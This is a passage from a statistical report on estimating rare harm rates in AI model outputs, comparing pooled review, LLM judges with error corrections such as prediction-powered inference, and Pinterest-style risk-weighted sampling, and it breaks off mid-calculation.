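| 8 | 282 of 6,100 | 3.8% | 0.59% |
| 16 | 393 of 3,050 | 11% | 0.86% |

The true rate was 0.10%, so pools of 16 would have overstated it more than eightfold. False alarms also grew faster with pool size than they would if each picture carried its own fixed risk. The original network wrongly flagged 0.18% of single pictures, and at that rate it would have flagged only 2.8% of clean pools of 16. Retesting removed nearly all of the false alarms, so they added some computation for Liang and Zou but reduced accuracy little. Anyone who skipped the retests to save money would have to measure the false alarm rate at the exact pool size used.

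Ghosh, Saxena and Rajwade (2023), in *Efficient Neural Network based Classification and Outlier Detection for Image Moderation*, trained a network to count the objectionable pictures in a pool of eight. It handled 100 pictures at a time in 50 overlapping pools, with each picture in four of them. The extra pools added little computation because the network computed each picture's early features once and reused them. A separate algorithm then used the 50 counts to work out which pictures were objectionable, much as one solves a number puzzle from its row and column totals.

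The counts were usually within one of the true number. Each picture was in four pools, so if the network missed it in one, it could still detect it in the other three. The method used about 61% as much computation as individual testing. But when only 0.1% of the pictures were objectionable, plain yes-or-no pools of eight with retests were faster, taking about 2,080 seconds to process a million pictures, compared with 3,000 for the counting method and 5,900 for individual testing. Counting was faster only when at least 4% of the pictures were objectionable.

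The errors again matter most when positives are rare. The network wrongly flagged about 2% of clean pools. If 0.1% of pictures are objectionable, only 0.8% of pools of eight contain one, so about seven in ten flagged pools would be clean. Ghosh and colleagues also found that the network missed positive pools more often at low rates, because most positive pools then contain just one objectionable picture.

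Little has followed directly from this work. *Verifiable Deep Quantitative Group Testing* (2025) uses a neural network for a later step, working out which items are positive from the pooled counts. Liang and Zou suggested extending their work to text, but no published study appears to have merged the internal features of several texts in this way. One obstacle is training data. Ghosh and colleagues trained their firearms network on 13,075 pictures of guns, and few developers have that many confirmed examples of a rare harm.

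### Finding a few positives in a long prompt

A language model that reads a batch of answers processes every token instead of merging the answers as the image networks do, so the cost per answer can't fall below b. Dilution could still occur if the model overlooks one answer among many.

The best figures on sensitivity by batch size come from medicine. In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) had four models screen 790 abstracts, 93 of them relevant, for a review of stem cell treatment after heart attacks. The models screened the set ten times at each of nine batch sizes, from one abstract to all 790.

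| Model | Sensitivity, batches of 100 | False alarm rate, batches of 100 | Sensitivity in larger batches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 5% | 98% at 790 |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 2% | 97–99% at 200, no usable output at 400 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 7% | 98% at 200 |
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 4% | 88% at 200, 48% at 400 |

An abstract is about as long as a short chatbot answer, so these results are encouraging. Larger batches even improved the results of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which caught only 85% of the relevant abstracts when it saw them one at a time. But sensitivity can collapse abruptly, as GPT-5 mini's did, and the output can still look normal. Every batch of 400 from GPT-5 mini came back in the right format. These models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may handle larger batches.

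But the relevant abstracts were not rare, averaging about 12 in a batch of 100. At a harm rate of 0.1%, about nine in ten batches of that size would contain nothing harmful. The false alarm rates, even GPT-5's 2%, are also far too high to estimate such a low harm rate by simply counting flagged items.

In another test, misses and false alarms both became more common even in quite small batches. In *When Memory Lies* (2026), GPT-4o checked 64 entries in an AI agent's memory of its surroundings to find those that were out of date. Sensitivity was 99.5% with one entry per prompt, 98.4% with ten and 95.5% with 20. Precision fell from 89% to 81%, so the number of false alarms rose by more than 80%. Token use fell from 18,700 to 2,200.

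Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, mixed toxic, offensive or hateful sentences with harmless ones, numbered them, and asked three small open models to list the harmful ones. When they added more harmless sentences but kept the number of harmful ones fixed, the models found fewer of the harmful ones. The models were also worse at finding implicit harm than explicit harm, and generally did best when the harmful sentences were near the beginning.

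The models estimated the share of harmful text more accurately in long prompts. When Llama-3-8B judged online comments one at a time, it flagged 37% of them as toxic, although only 11% were. When it read many sentences together, the share it flagged was close to the true share, even though it often flagged the wrong ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a model given many sentences together can estimate roughly how many are harmful but can't identify which ones.

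The estimate was good because the misses and false alarms roughly cancelled out, which an auditor who wants only a rate can't count on when harm is rarer. In the dilution tests, at least one sentence in 20 was harmful. At a harm rate of 0.1%, misses can lower the estimate by at most 0.1 percentage points, while a false alarm rate of only 1% raises it by about 1 point, so the two can cancel out only if false alarms are extremely rare.

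### Whether machine pooling is worth the trouble

No published test appears to have measured whether a model can find one harmful answer among dozens of long ones, but a developer could run one cheaply using pools seeded with known harmful answers and pools of confirmed harmless ones. Unlike human reviewers, a model keeps no memory between separate prompts, so the developer can test it on the same harmful answers alone, in batches of ten and in batches of 50. Any difference in sensitivity would then come from the batch rather than the choice of answers.

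Batching saves little money, however. Suppose an auditor wants to grade 50,000 answers of 500 tokens each, with 1,000 tokens of instructions. Grading them one at a time uses 75 million input tokens, and grading them in batches of 50 uses 26 million. At the $1 per million tokens that Pipal and colleagues list for Claude Haiku 4.5, batching would save $49. If it raised the false alarm rate by one percentage point, people would have to check about 500 more flagged answers, which would take more than eight hours at a minute each.

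A better grader costs more, but not enough to change the conclusion for an audit of this size. At list prices, gpt-5.5 cost about 0.4 cents per item in Hilbig's tests, which comes to a little over $200 for 50,000 items of similar length. Hilbig sent 7,605 single-item requests through OpenAI's discounted service for non-urgent jobs, and all of them succeeded, so an auditor can save money without putting several items in one prompt.

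An auditor who uses a language model as the grader should therefore usually have it grade outputs one at a time, or in small batches with a separate label for each output, and focus on measuring the grader's errors against human labels. Asking for one verdict on a whole pool makes sense only if each verdict takes a lot of work, as when a grader investigates for many minutes, and if one investigation can cover many outputs with little extra work.

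## Correcting failure rates for an imperfect AI judge

An auditor who has a language model grade outputs one at a time still has to correct for its mistakes. The malaria researchers in Kenya made the same kind of correction with two measured error rates and a formula. Several groups have now adapted the idea to AI judges, which are models that grade other models' outputs. Their methods combine a small set of outputs labelled by both people and the judge with a large set labelled only by the judge. These methods work well when failures are common but lose nearly all their benefit at the harm rates developers report.

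### A test that allows for the judge's mistakes

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a model's failure rate R is below a limit α set in advance. They start from the hypothesis that the model is not good enough, and certify it only if the evidence is strong enough to reject that:

H₀: R ≥ α, against H₁: R < α.

The test should wrongly certify a bad model at most 5% of the time.

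First, people label a random sample of outputs, and the judge labels the same sample. These labels give estimates of the judge's sensitivity, s, and its false alarm rate, f. (The paper calls these the true and false positive rates.) If the model were exactly at the limit, the judge would flag a share of its outputs equal to

α′ = f + (s − f)α.

The judge then labels the large set. The model passes if the share flagged is below a threshold c, which is α′ minus a safety margin:

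c = α′ − 1.645 × √( α′(1 − α′)/n + α²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/m₀ ).

Here n is the size of the large set, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of failures and acceptable outputs in the human-labelled set. The three terms under the root account for chance variation in the large set, uncertainty about s and uncertainty about f.

Suppose the limit is 25%, and people find 20 failures among 100 outputs they label. The judge flags 18 of the 20 failures and 4 of the 80 acceptable outputs, so s is 90%, f is 5% and α′ is 26.3%. With 10,000 outputs in the large set, the threshold is 22.1%, but it would be 25.5% if the auditor knew the judge's error rates exactly. About 97% of the variance under the root comes from the 100 human labels, so another 10,000 judge labels would hardly help.

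### What the guarantee covers

Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of wrongly certifying a model is at most 5% plus a remainder that shrinks with the square roots of n, m₁ and m₀. They call this a finite-sample guarantee, but they don't give the size of the remainder, which could be large if the human-labelled set contains only a few failures. In their simulations, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, the rate of wrong certification stayed below 5% even when the judge flagged most of the acceptable outputs.

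In one of their examples, a small model classified tweets as hate speech or not, with a true error rate of 41% against a limit of 30%. In a sample of 25 human-labelled tweets, the judge happened to raise false alarms on nine of the 17 that the model had classified correctly, which put f at 53%. The judge flagged only 45% of the large set, so the test wrongly certified the model. But a flagged share below the false alarm rate implies a negative failure rate, here about −17%. An auditor should treat a negative rate as a sign of bad calibration rather than evidence that the model is safe.

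The researchers also ran the test on two collections of online comments, where a failure was a wrong classification by a small model, and on answers from an older chatbot, Alpaca-7B, that people had labelled safe or unsafe. They compared it with a direct test that uses only the human labels. With an accurate judge, the noisy test certified good models more often than the direct test. With a poor judge it could do worse. In large samples, the noisy test does better only if

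(s − f)² > [ α²s(1 − s)/R + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/(1 − R) ] / [ R(1 − R) ].

If a model fails 15% of the time and the limit is 25%, a judge with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate easily meets this condition, while one with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate narrowly misses it.

### Getting more from the human labels

The noisy test can do worse than the direct test because it uses the human labels only to calibrate the judge, and doesn't use the number of failures among them. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, uses that number. It subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labelled set from the share of the large set that the judge flags. In the example of 100 labels, the judge flagged 22 outputs and people found 20 failures, so the judge overstated the rate by two percentage points. If it flags 24% of the large set, the estimate is 22%.

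Prediction-powered inference doesn't require a model of the judge's errors. The judge can be much worse on medical questions than on coding ones, as long as the human-labelled set is a random sample of the same traffic. With the correction formula, an auditor can add known failures to the human-labelled set, as with seeded pools, provided that the judge misses them about as often as it misses failures in real traffic. Adding them to prediction-powered inference without reweighting would bias the estimate.

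A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = failure share in the human-labelled set + λ × (share flagged in the large set − share flagged in the human-labelled set).

With λ = 1, PPI++ is the original prediction-powered method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the original method has lower variance than the correction formula in large samples. They also show that for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, too, prediction-powered methods usually certified good models more often than the noisy test, though no practical method matched a test given the true error rates. Feng and colleagues accept the noisy test's lower certification rate because it reports the judge's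 two error rates, which help a developer choose a judge.

### Limiting the judge's error rates

That gap suggests an auditor who knows something about the judge's error rates should use that knowledge. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, do this by fitting R, s and f together by maximum likelihood. For a human-labelled output, the probability is Rs that it is a failure the judge flags, R(1 − s) that it is a failure the judge misses, (1 − R)f that it is a false alarm, and (1 − R)(1 − f) that it is a correct pass. An output with only a judge label is flagged with probability f + (s − f)R. The fit maximises the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over both sets of outputs.

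Without limits on s and f, this is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. But with only a few dozen human labels, the fit can produce implausible error rates. Shen and colleagues therefore restrict s and f to 75% credible intervals, ranges calculated from the human-labelled set that should each contain the true value with 75% probability. The intervals narrow as labels accumulate.

On toxic comments and chatbot answers, the restricted fit had a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than PPI++ and similar methods, roughly the reduction that 10% more human labels would give. A stratified version, which sorts outputs by the judge's confidence and fits each group separately, had an error up to about 30% lower than the best competing method's. Both gains were largest when there were few human labels.

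The restriction can also introduce bias. Shen and colleagues analyse the simpler case in which the auditor fixes s and f at slightly wrong values. More labels shrink the restricted fit's advantage in variance but don't remove its bias, so with enough labels the unrestricted fit is more accurate. Their analysis doesn't cover the intervals they actually use.

When failures are rare, an error in the judge's false alarm rate, f, biases the estimated failure rate far more than an equal error in its sensitivity, s. The bias is (1 − R)/R times as large, where R is the true failure rate, or 999 times as large when R is 0.1%.

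### Why rare failures defeat the correction

At a failure rate of 0.1%, a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate flags 1.089% of outputs. The same judge flags 1% of outputs from a model that never fails, so the audit has to detect a difference of 0.089 percentage points.

The standard error of an estimated false alarm rate is √(f(1 − f)/m₀). With f at 1%, 396 human-labelled acceptable outputs give a standard error of 0.5 points, more than five times the difference to be detected. To reduce it to 0.05 points, people would have to label

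m₀ = 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.0005² = 39,600

acceptable outputs, which would take 660 hours at a minute each. A 95% margin of 0.05 points would require about 152,000.

Even with 39,600 labels, the corrected failure rate would have a standard error of about 0.056 percentage points, more than half the true rate. If those labels came from a random sample, they would include about 40 failures. Estimating the failure rate from these labels alone would give a standard error of 0.016 points, so the auditor would do better to ignore the judge.

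The next table applies Chen and colleagues' variance formulas to the same judge. It shows how many human labels alone would be as informative as one human label combined with unlimited judge labels.

| Failure rate | Correction formula | Original prediction-powered inference | PPI++ or unrestricted likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1% | 0.73 | 0.91 | 1.73 |
| 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.08 |

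At a 10% failure rate, all of these methods make each human label as informative as at least four labels used without the judge. At 0.1%, the first two make each label less than a tenth as informative as it would be without the judge. PPI++ avoids this loss by giving the judge a weight of only about 0.08, so it gains almost nothing from the judge.

The noisy test has the same difficulty. If the limit is 0.2% and the true rate is 0.1%, a judge with 90% sensitivity needs a false alarm rate below about 0.045% to improve on human labels alone. The false alarm rates reported for language models screening abstracts were all well above that.

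These calculations assume large samples and can fail on small ones. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a random set of 1,000 human labels has a 37% chance of containing no failures. The judge's sensitivity is then zero divided by zero, so the noisy test can't run. PPI++ is more dangerous, because in the form that Feng and colleagues tested, its weight, estimate and standard error all become zero and the model passes whatever the limit. A model exactly at a limit of 0.1% would therefore pass at least 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be poor for rare failures, and suggest exact binomial intervals as a remedy.

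*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same shortage of failures. Direct sampling with a budget of 1,024 labels found no failures in most of the targets.

The restricted likelihood does not solve the problem either. Shen and colleagues simulated a true failure rate of 1% and an excellent judge, with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate. With 100 human labels, the average estimate was 1.8%, and the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was 7.7 percentage points. Simply counting the failures among the 100 human labels, or always estimating zero, would have had a typical error of one percentage point.

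If the auditor checks every flagged output a second time, they don't need to estimate the judge's false alarm rate. With 50,000 outputs and the judge that has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate, they would reread about 545 outputs, which would take about nine hours, and find about 45 real failures. They would still need to measure the judge's sensitivity.

### Error rates measured on other outputs

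Because calibration takes so many labels, a developer may want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them. The correction formula remains valid when the failure rate changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an output is really a failure. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this condition can fail badly.

Fiedler had judges mark two models' answers to exam questions and compared s − f, a measure of how well a judge tells right from wrong, between the two models. In biology, the judge Gemma 4 31B had an s − f of 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on the other's. The correction divides by s − f, so a low value magnifies any error from using rates measured on another model's answers. In one comparison, reusing the calibration this way made the better model look clearly worse.

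None of these papers tests pooled verdicts, so applying their results to pools is an inference. But moving from single outputs to pools of 50 changes the judge's task at least as much as moving from one model's answers to another's. Auditors should therefore measure the judge's error rates on pools of the same size as those in the audit.

For example, the firearm-detection network's false alarms grew faster than its single-picture error rate implied. Using that error rate to correct its results for pools of 16 gives an estimated firearm rate of 0.68%, but the true rate was 0.10%.

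Calibrating the judge on single outputs would be too imprecise even if the results carried over to pools. If each harmless output in a pool of 50 has an independent 1% chance of causing a false alarm, an uncertainty of 0.5 percentage points in that rate creates an uncertainty of about 15 points in the share of clean pools flagged. That is more than five times the increase in the share of pools flagged that harmful outputs cause at a harm rate of 0.1%.

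Feng and colleagues' margin can be calculated for pools in the same way, with seeded pools replacing human-labelled failures and confirmed clean pools replacing acceptable outputs. For example, an audit might test 1,000 pools of 50 outputs where the harm rate is 0.1%, using a judge that has a pooled sensitivity of 80% and wrongly flags 1% of clean pools.

| Seeded pools | Clean pools | Standard error, as a share of the harm rate |
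| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rates known exactly | Error rates known exactly | 18% |
| 100 | 100 | 31% |
| 400 | 100 | 31% |
| 100 | 400 | 23% |

Adding 300 clean pools reduces the error by more than a quarter, while adding 300 seeded pools hardly changes the result. But for 400 clean pools, somebody has to confirm that 20,000 outputs are harmless. An auditor could reshuffle a smaller stock, though the same few misleading outputs would keep causing false alarms in different pools. Reading the output behind each yes a second time usually takes less work, because the audit then needs hardly any clean pools.

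## Pinterest's weighted sampling of policy violations

Corrections for an imperfect judge fail at low harm rates because a random sample contains so few harmful outputs. Pooling helps by covering more outputs with each verdict. Some social media platforms instead judge one item at a time, but favor items that are more likely to break a rule when sampling, then adjust the estimate for this. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, where it has run daily for over a year.

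### How the system draws and weights its sample

The system measures the share of a day's views that went to content violating a policy. If item j had C_j views, and Y_j is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, that share is

θ = Σ C_j Y_j / Σ C_j.

Facebook uses the same measure and notes that a post seen a million times is then a million times more likely to be sampled than one seen once.

Pinterest's existing safety models give each item a risk score s_j. The system draws items with a probability q_j proportional to

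C_j^ν (s_j^γ + ε).

The exponents control how strongly views and scores affect the draw, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε gives every item some chance of selection, even if its score is almost zero. Items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median.

A language model then labels each sampled item, without using the risk score. The estimate is

θ̂ = Σ (C_i Y_i / q_i) / Σ (C_i / q_i),

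where both sums run over the sampled items. Each item counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. With both exponents at 1 the views cancel, leaving each item with a weight of 1/(s + ε). A violation with a score of 0.9 counts for about 1.1, and one with a score of 0.01 counts for nearly 100.

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error depends on how much the weighted labels vary. Pinterest also recalculates the estimate on random resamples of the day's draws and flags days when a few heavily weighted violations largely determine the estimate.

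Two changes made daily measurement affordable. Replacing human reviewers with a language model cut costs more than tenfold and the wait for labels about fifteenfold. Compared with sampling by views alone, weighting by risk score also raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. In these areas, 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day are typically enough to detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence from one week to the next. At a minute per item, human reviewers would need almost 1,700 hours to label one day's sample of 100,000.

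Pinterest keeps its prevalences confidential, but the published figures imply a rough minimum. In the area with 100,000 labels a day, that precision requires at least about 530 violations in each daily sample, so the prevalence must be about 0.05% or more. The method therefore seems to work at rates similar to those of some AI harms, given a very large number of labels.

### Why a poor score does not bias the estimate

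A single draw selects item j with probability q_j and then adds C_j Y_j / q_j to the top of the fraction. Its average contribution is

Σ q_j × (C_j Y_j / q_j) = Σ C_j Y_j.

The selection probabilities cancel, whatever they were. The bottom of the fraction averages out to the total number of views in the same way. Even random scores would give the right answer on average, as long as every violation had some chance of selection. (A ratio of two estimates has a small bias of its own, which shrinks as the sample grows. An auditor who knows the total from the logs can divide by that instead.)

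A poor score makes the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, and drew samples of 10,000. Using the score narrowed the interval by about 46%, as much as labelling 3.4 times as many items would. When they made the score worse at separating violations from other items, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, but the interval widened by 27% and then 63%. With the worst score, the interval was still about 12% narrower than with no score.

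This test was fairly easy, because violations still scored higher on average than other items. A real classifier might give very low scores to every violation of one kind. The estimate would still be unbiased, but it could be far less precise.

### When one low-scoring violation decides the result

Suppose a developer has 100,000 logged outputs, of which 100 are harmful, a harm rate of 0.1%. A classifier gives high scores to 1,000 outputs, including 80 of the harmful ones. The other 20 are among the 99,000 low-scoring outputs. Reviewers who make no mistakes read 500 outputs from each group.

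Each high-scoring output in the sample stands for two outputs, and each low-scoring one stands for 198. On average, the reviewers find 40 harmful outputs in the high-scoring group and 0.1 in the low-scoring group. In about nine audits out of ten, they find none in the low-scoring group, and the estimate is around 0.08%. In most of the rest they find one, which adds 0.198 percentage points and brings the estimate to about 0.28%. The estimate averages 0.1% over many audits, but hardly any single audit produces that figure. More than 95% of the estimate's variance comes from the low-scoring group.

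The table compares ways the developer could divide the same 1,000 reviews. A plain random sample of 1,000 would have a standard error of 0.100 points. The last column is for a classifier that gave low scores to all 100 harmful outputs.

| Reviews of high- and low-scoring outputs | Harmful outputs found, on average | Standard error, in percentage points | Standard error if all harm scored low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
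| 10 and 990 | 1 | 0.097 | 0.100 |
| 160 and 840 | 13 | 0.053 | 0.109 |
| 500 and 500 | 40 | 0.064 | 0.141 |
| 800 and 200 | 64 | 0.100 | 0.222 |

The last design finds 64 times as many harmful outputs as random sampling but is no more precise. It samples in proportion to each output's probability of harm. With N outputs, a harm rate of p, and a probability g_j that output j is harmful, the variance of the estimate from one draw is

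Σ g_j / (N² q_j) − p².

The sum equals p when q_j is proportional to g_j, and also when every output has the same chance of selection. The extra harmful outputs sampled in the first case add no precision because the weights vary so much. The 6- to 11-fold rise in violations that Pinterest reports therefore isn't enough to determine how much precision the system gained.

The second design, with 160 and 840 reviews, is the best. Liu (2019) derives the rule behind it in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, which describes how Google measures violations on YouTube. The variance is lowest when the chance of selection is proportional to the square root of g_j. In the example, high-scoring outputs are about 400 times as likely to be harmful as low-scoring ones, so each should be about 20 times as likely to enter the sample. Each review then provides as much information as about 3.5 reviews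 of randomly chosen outputs. The design is also fairly safe, since the standard error would rise by only 9% even if the classifier missed all the harm.

At YouTube, weighted sampling more than tripled the number of violations in the sample and narrowed the interval by over 30%, about as much as doubling the size of a random sample would.

The square-root rule applies to probabilities, and a raw risk score may be on a very different scale. In Pinterest's simulation, the chance that a low-scoring item is a violation rises with roughly the 4.5th power of its score, so the rule suggests a γ of about 2.25. Of the values Dobi and colleagues tried, 2 gave the narrowest interval. With γ at 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but a few items had such large weights that the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ at 1. Dobi and colleagues advise raising γ only until the sample contains enough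 violations.

Past labels can show how risky each range of scores is. But Liu warns that if earlier samples contained no violations in some range, its estimated risk is zero, so the rule stops sampling there and would miss any violations that appeared later. One safeguard is to draw a fraction λ of the sample uniformly at random, which prevents any item from counting for more than 1/λ times what it would in a uniform sample. In the example, drawing half the sample this way in the 800-and-200 design would cut its standard error from 0.100 to 0.059 points.

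### Intervals that are too narrow

The same example shows why the usual interval is unreliable. If reviewers find nothing harmful in the 500 low-scoring outputs, the estimated variance for that group is zero, and the calculated standard error is 0.012 points, about a fifth of the true one. Resampling the same draws doesn't help, because no resample can contain a harmful output that the original sample lacked.

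Liu found a milder version of this in a simulation with 1,000 samples. When the low-risk group contained no violations, the standard error was 40% too small on average. Ordinary confidence intervals performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000. A version of Wilson's interval adapted to several groups did better, and Google uses it for YouTube.

An auditor who doesn't trust the classifier can also apply the rule of three to the low-scoring group. If 500 reviews there find no harm, the group's harm rate could still be as high as 0.6%, six times the true overall rate. If a random sample of 1,000 outputs contained no harm, the upper bound for all outputs would be 0.3%. Weighted sampling is therefore a poor way to show that a model is safe, unless the auditor has good evidence that the classifier seldom misses harm.

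### Labels must still be accurate

Weighting corrects for how the auditor chose the items, but not for wrong labels. False alarms inflate the estimate of a low harm rate in any sample, and in a weighted sample a single false alarm can have a very large effect. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the 500 low-scoring outputs would produce on average 0.5 false alarms and only 0.1 genuine findings, and each flagged output would add 0.198 points to the estimate. Somebody should therefore recheck every low-scoring output that the grader flags, which takes almost no time because most audits have one or none. After an unexpected change, Pinterest similarly relabels the sample and has policy specialists examine the violations that affect the estimate most.

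Pinterest writes its prompts to keep false alarms low. It normally reports the uncorrected figure, but corrects it once the false alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. Before launching a metric, it compares the language model's results with a majority vote of three human reviews and with a gold set of items labelled by policy specialists. After launch, people check a random subsample of the daily items.

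On gold sets for two policy areas, a majority vote of three language-model labels scored below a single human reviewer. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 1.8 points lower in one area and 0.6 points lower in the other. Individual models varied more. In one of the two areas, their recall ranged from 14 points below the reviewer's to four points above.

Those scores are weak evidence of the false alarm rate in ordinary traffic. The published differences imply that in the second area, where specialists had not yet reviewed the prompt, the three-label vote wrongly flagged at least 1.9% of the acceptable items in the gold set. The rate in ordinary traffic should be much lower, because gold sets probably contain many borderline cases. But at a prevalence of 0.05%, Pinterest's rule would require a rate below 0.005%. By the rule of three, confirming that would take about 60,000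 acceptable items with no false alarms.

Dobi and colleagues say that in many policy areas, daily changes reflect labelling quality and shifts in topic more than sampling error. Labelling more items would reduce only the sampling error.

### Active testing of language models

Researchers who test language models have tried a similar approach, called active testing. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used a second model to predict which questions the tested model would get wrong. They were more likely to label those questions, and used inverse weights to keep the estimate unbiased. This typically cut the squared error by 25% to 50% compared with random selection. The tests covered classification tasks and older models, such as Llama 2.

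The method failed on one set of film reviews because many of the labels were wrong. Of the 45 reviews where the tested model disagreed most strongly with the label, three quarters were mislabelled. A search for surprising failures also turns up labelling mistakes, much as false alarms distort a weighted audit. Removing the doubtful reviews solved the problem.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that this kind of weighting did no better than random sampling when models wrote out their answers. The surrogate was often confident about questions that were hard for the tested model, so those questions were rarely chosen and had huge weights when they were. The researchers instead sorted questions into five groups by how much the surrogate's repeated answers differed, and sampled somewhat more from the uncertain groups.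 This saved 15% to 28% of labels. Apart from rounding, their formula never samples one group at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another, which limits the damage from a misleading surrogate.

Stronger weighting is riskier. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared methods on 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence. The effect of sampling more from groups where an automatic score was uncertain ranged from a 49.5% fall in mean squared error to a 71.7% rise. In the worst case, the scorer rated the answers in its top group almost certain to be supported by their evidence, but only 77% were. That group got five human labels when it should have had about 25.

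They recommend starting by sampling each score group in proportion to its size. This is sensible when failures are common, but the 10-and-990 design does this and is barely better than random sampling. To do much better when harm is rare, an auditor has to sample high-scoring outputs more heavily and accept some risk that the score is misleading.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian et al., 2026) reduces the variance further by combining active testing with predictions from another model. Its results so far cover image and tabular data.

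### From user posts to AI outputs

The inverse weights and the square-root rule apply unchanged to AI outputs. An auditor can sample from the logs without access to the model's weights, which Angell and colleagues needed in order to sample from an altered copy of the model. View counts mostly drop out of the formula, because an AI answer usually has one reader. That makes the formula simpler, but auditors lose an advantage that platforms have, since one label on a popular post covers thousands of views.

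Suitable risk scores exist for some harms. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight classifier that scores user requests and AI responses in 14 harm categories. The classifier needs no policy prompt and generates no text, so scoring 100,000 outputs should cost little compared with 1,000 human reviews. For less familiar misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use, a developer may first have to collect confirmed examples and build a classifier from them.

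Scores can also become less useful over time. Liu notes that people who break YouTube's rules may learn to upload videos that the classifier misses. AI developers could cause a similar problem by using a classifier to train a model or block its answers, because the harmful outputs that remain will mostly be ones that the classifier scores as safe. The audit should therefore use a different classifier, preferably one trained on different data.

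Comparing models is another weak point. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses daily labels to learn how often items with each score break a rule, then estimates prevalence in experiments from the scores alone. In about 300 checks, the 95% interval contained the language model's own estimate 92% of the time. A new AI model may write differently enough to change how scores relate to harm, so a developer would need new labels for each model.

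### What pooling offers instead

Weighted sampling avoids dilution because a reviewer still judges one output at a time. Error rates measured on single outputs apply, but only if the auditor measures them on a similar mix of outputs. In the 500-and-500 design, 4% of the outputs reviewers read are harmful, compared with 0.1% of traffic. Reviewers will probably miss fewer of them, but they will also see more borderline cases. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate error rates on a subsample of the same draws, with the same weights.

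The gain from weighted sampling depends on how well the score ranks harmful outputs above harmless ones. If the highest-scoring 1% of outputs contains half of the harm, the best design makes each review as informative as about 1.7 reviews of randomly chosen outputs. If it contains 95%, each review is as informative as about ten. Pooling doesn't require a score, so it is more useful for harms that no classifier detects.

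An auditor could also combine the two methods by reading high-scoring outputs one at a time and pooling the low-scoring ones. Most of the uncertainty comes from the low-scoring outputs, and harm is so rare among them that even large pools would seldom contain more than one harmful output. But the seeded pools would need harmful outputs that the classifier scored as safe, and those are the hardest to collect.

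## Four review designs compared on one 40-hour audit

Pooling, skimming and weighted sampling each save time under some conditions, but the examples so far used different harm rates and reading times. This section compares them on one hypothetical audit with a fixed budget. A developer has a log of several million outputs, 0.1% of them harmful, and can pay for 40 hours (144,000 seconds) of review. Reading an output in full takes 60 seconds, and each verdict takes another ten seconds, whether it covers one output or fifty. At first, we assume that reviewers who read in full make no mistakes and that the auditor draws every output at random.

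Sixty seconds may be too few for long answers. Crowd workers in *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) averaged 129 seconds to mark up one generated text. People handle short posts much faster. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a cost of $0.083 per TikTok comment at about $12 an hour, which implies roughly 25 seconds each. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) describes moderators in India who get about 1,500 items per eight-hour shift, or 19 seconds each, and often make whichever decision is quickest. In this audit, reviewers who skim spend 20 seconds per output.

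### What 40 hours buy

**Single review.** Each output takes 70 seconds, so reviewers get through 144,000/70, or 2,057 outputs, with 2.06 harmful ones among them on average. The standard error, as a share of the harm rate, is

√((1 − p)/(np)) = √(0.999/2.057) = 70%.

**Fully read pools.** A pool of 50 takes 10 + 50 × 60 = 3,010 seconds, which allows 47 whole pools, or 2,350 outputs. The chance that a pool contains something harmful is 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.88%. The standard error of the pooled estimate is

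(0.999/50) × √(0.0488/(47 × 0.9512)) = 0.066 percentage points,

or 66% of the harm rate. As the cost formula for crowd work implies, pooling saves only overhead here.

**Skimmed pools.** A pool now takes 10 + 50 × 20 = 1,010 seconds, so reviewers cover 142 pools, or 7,100 outputs. They notice each harmful output with probability 0.6, and flag a pool with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0006)^50, or 2.96%. The auditor applies the basic formula and divides the result by 0.6, much as Brault and colleagues correct for infections too weak to show up in a pool. This gives a standard error of

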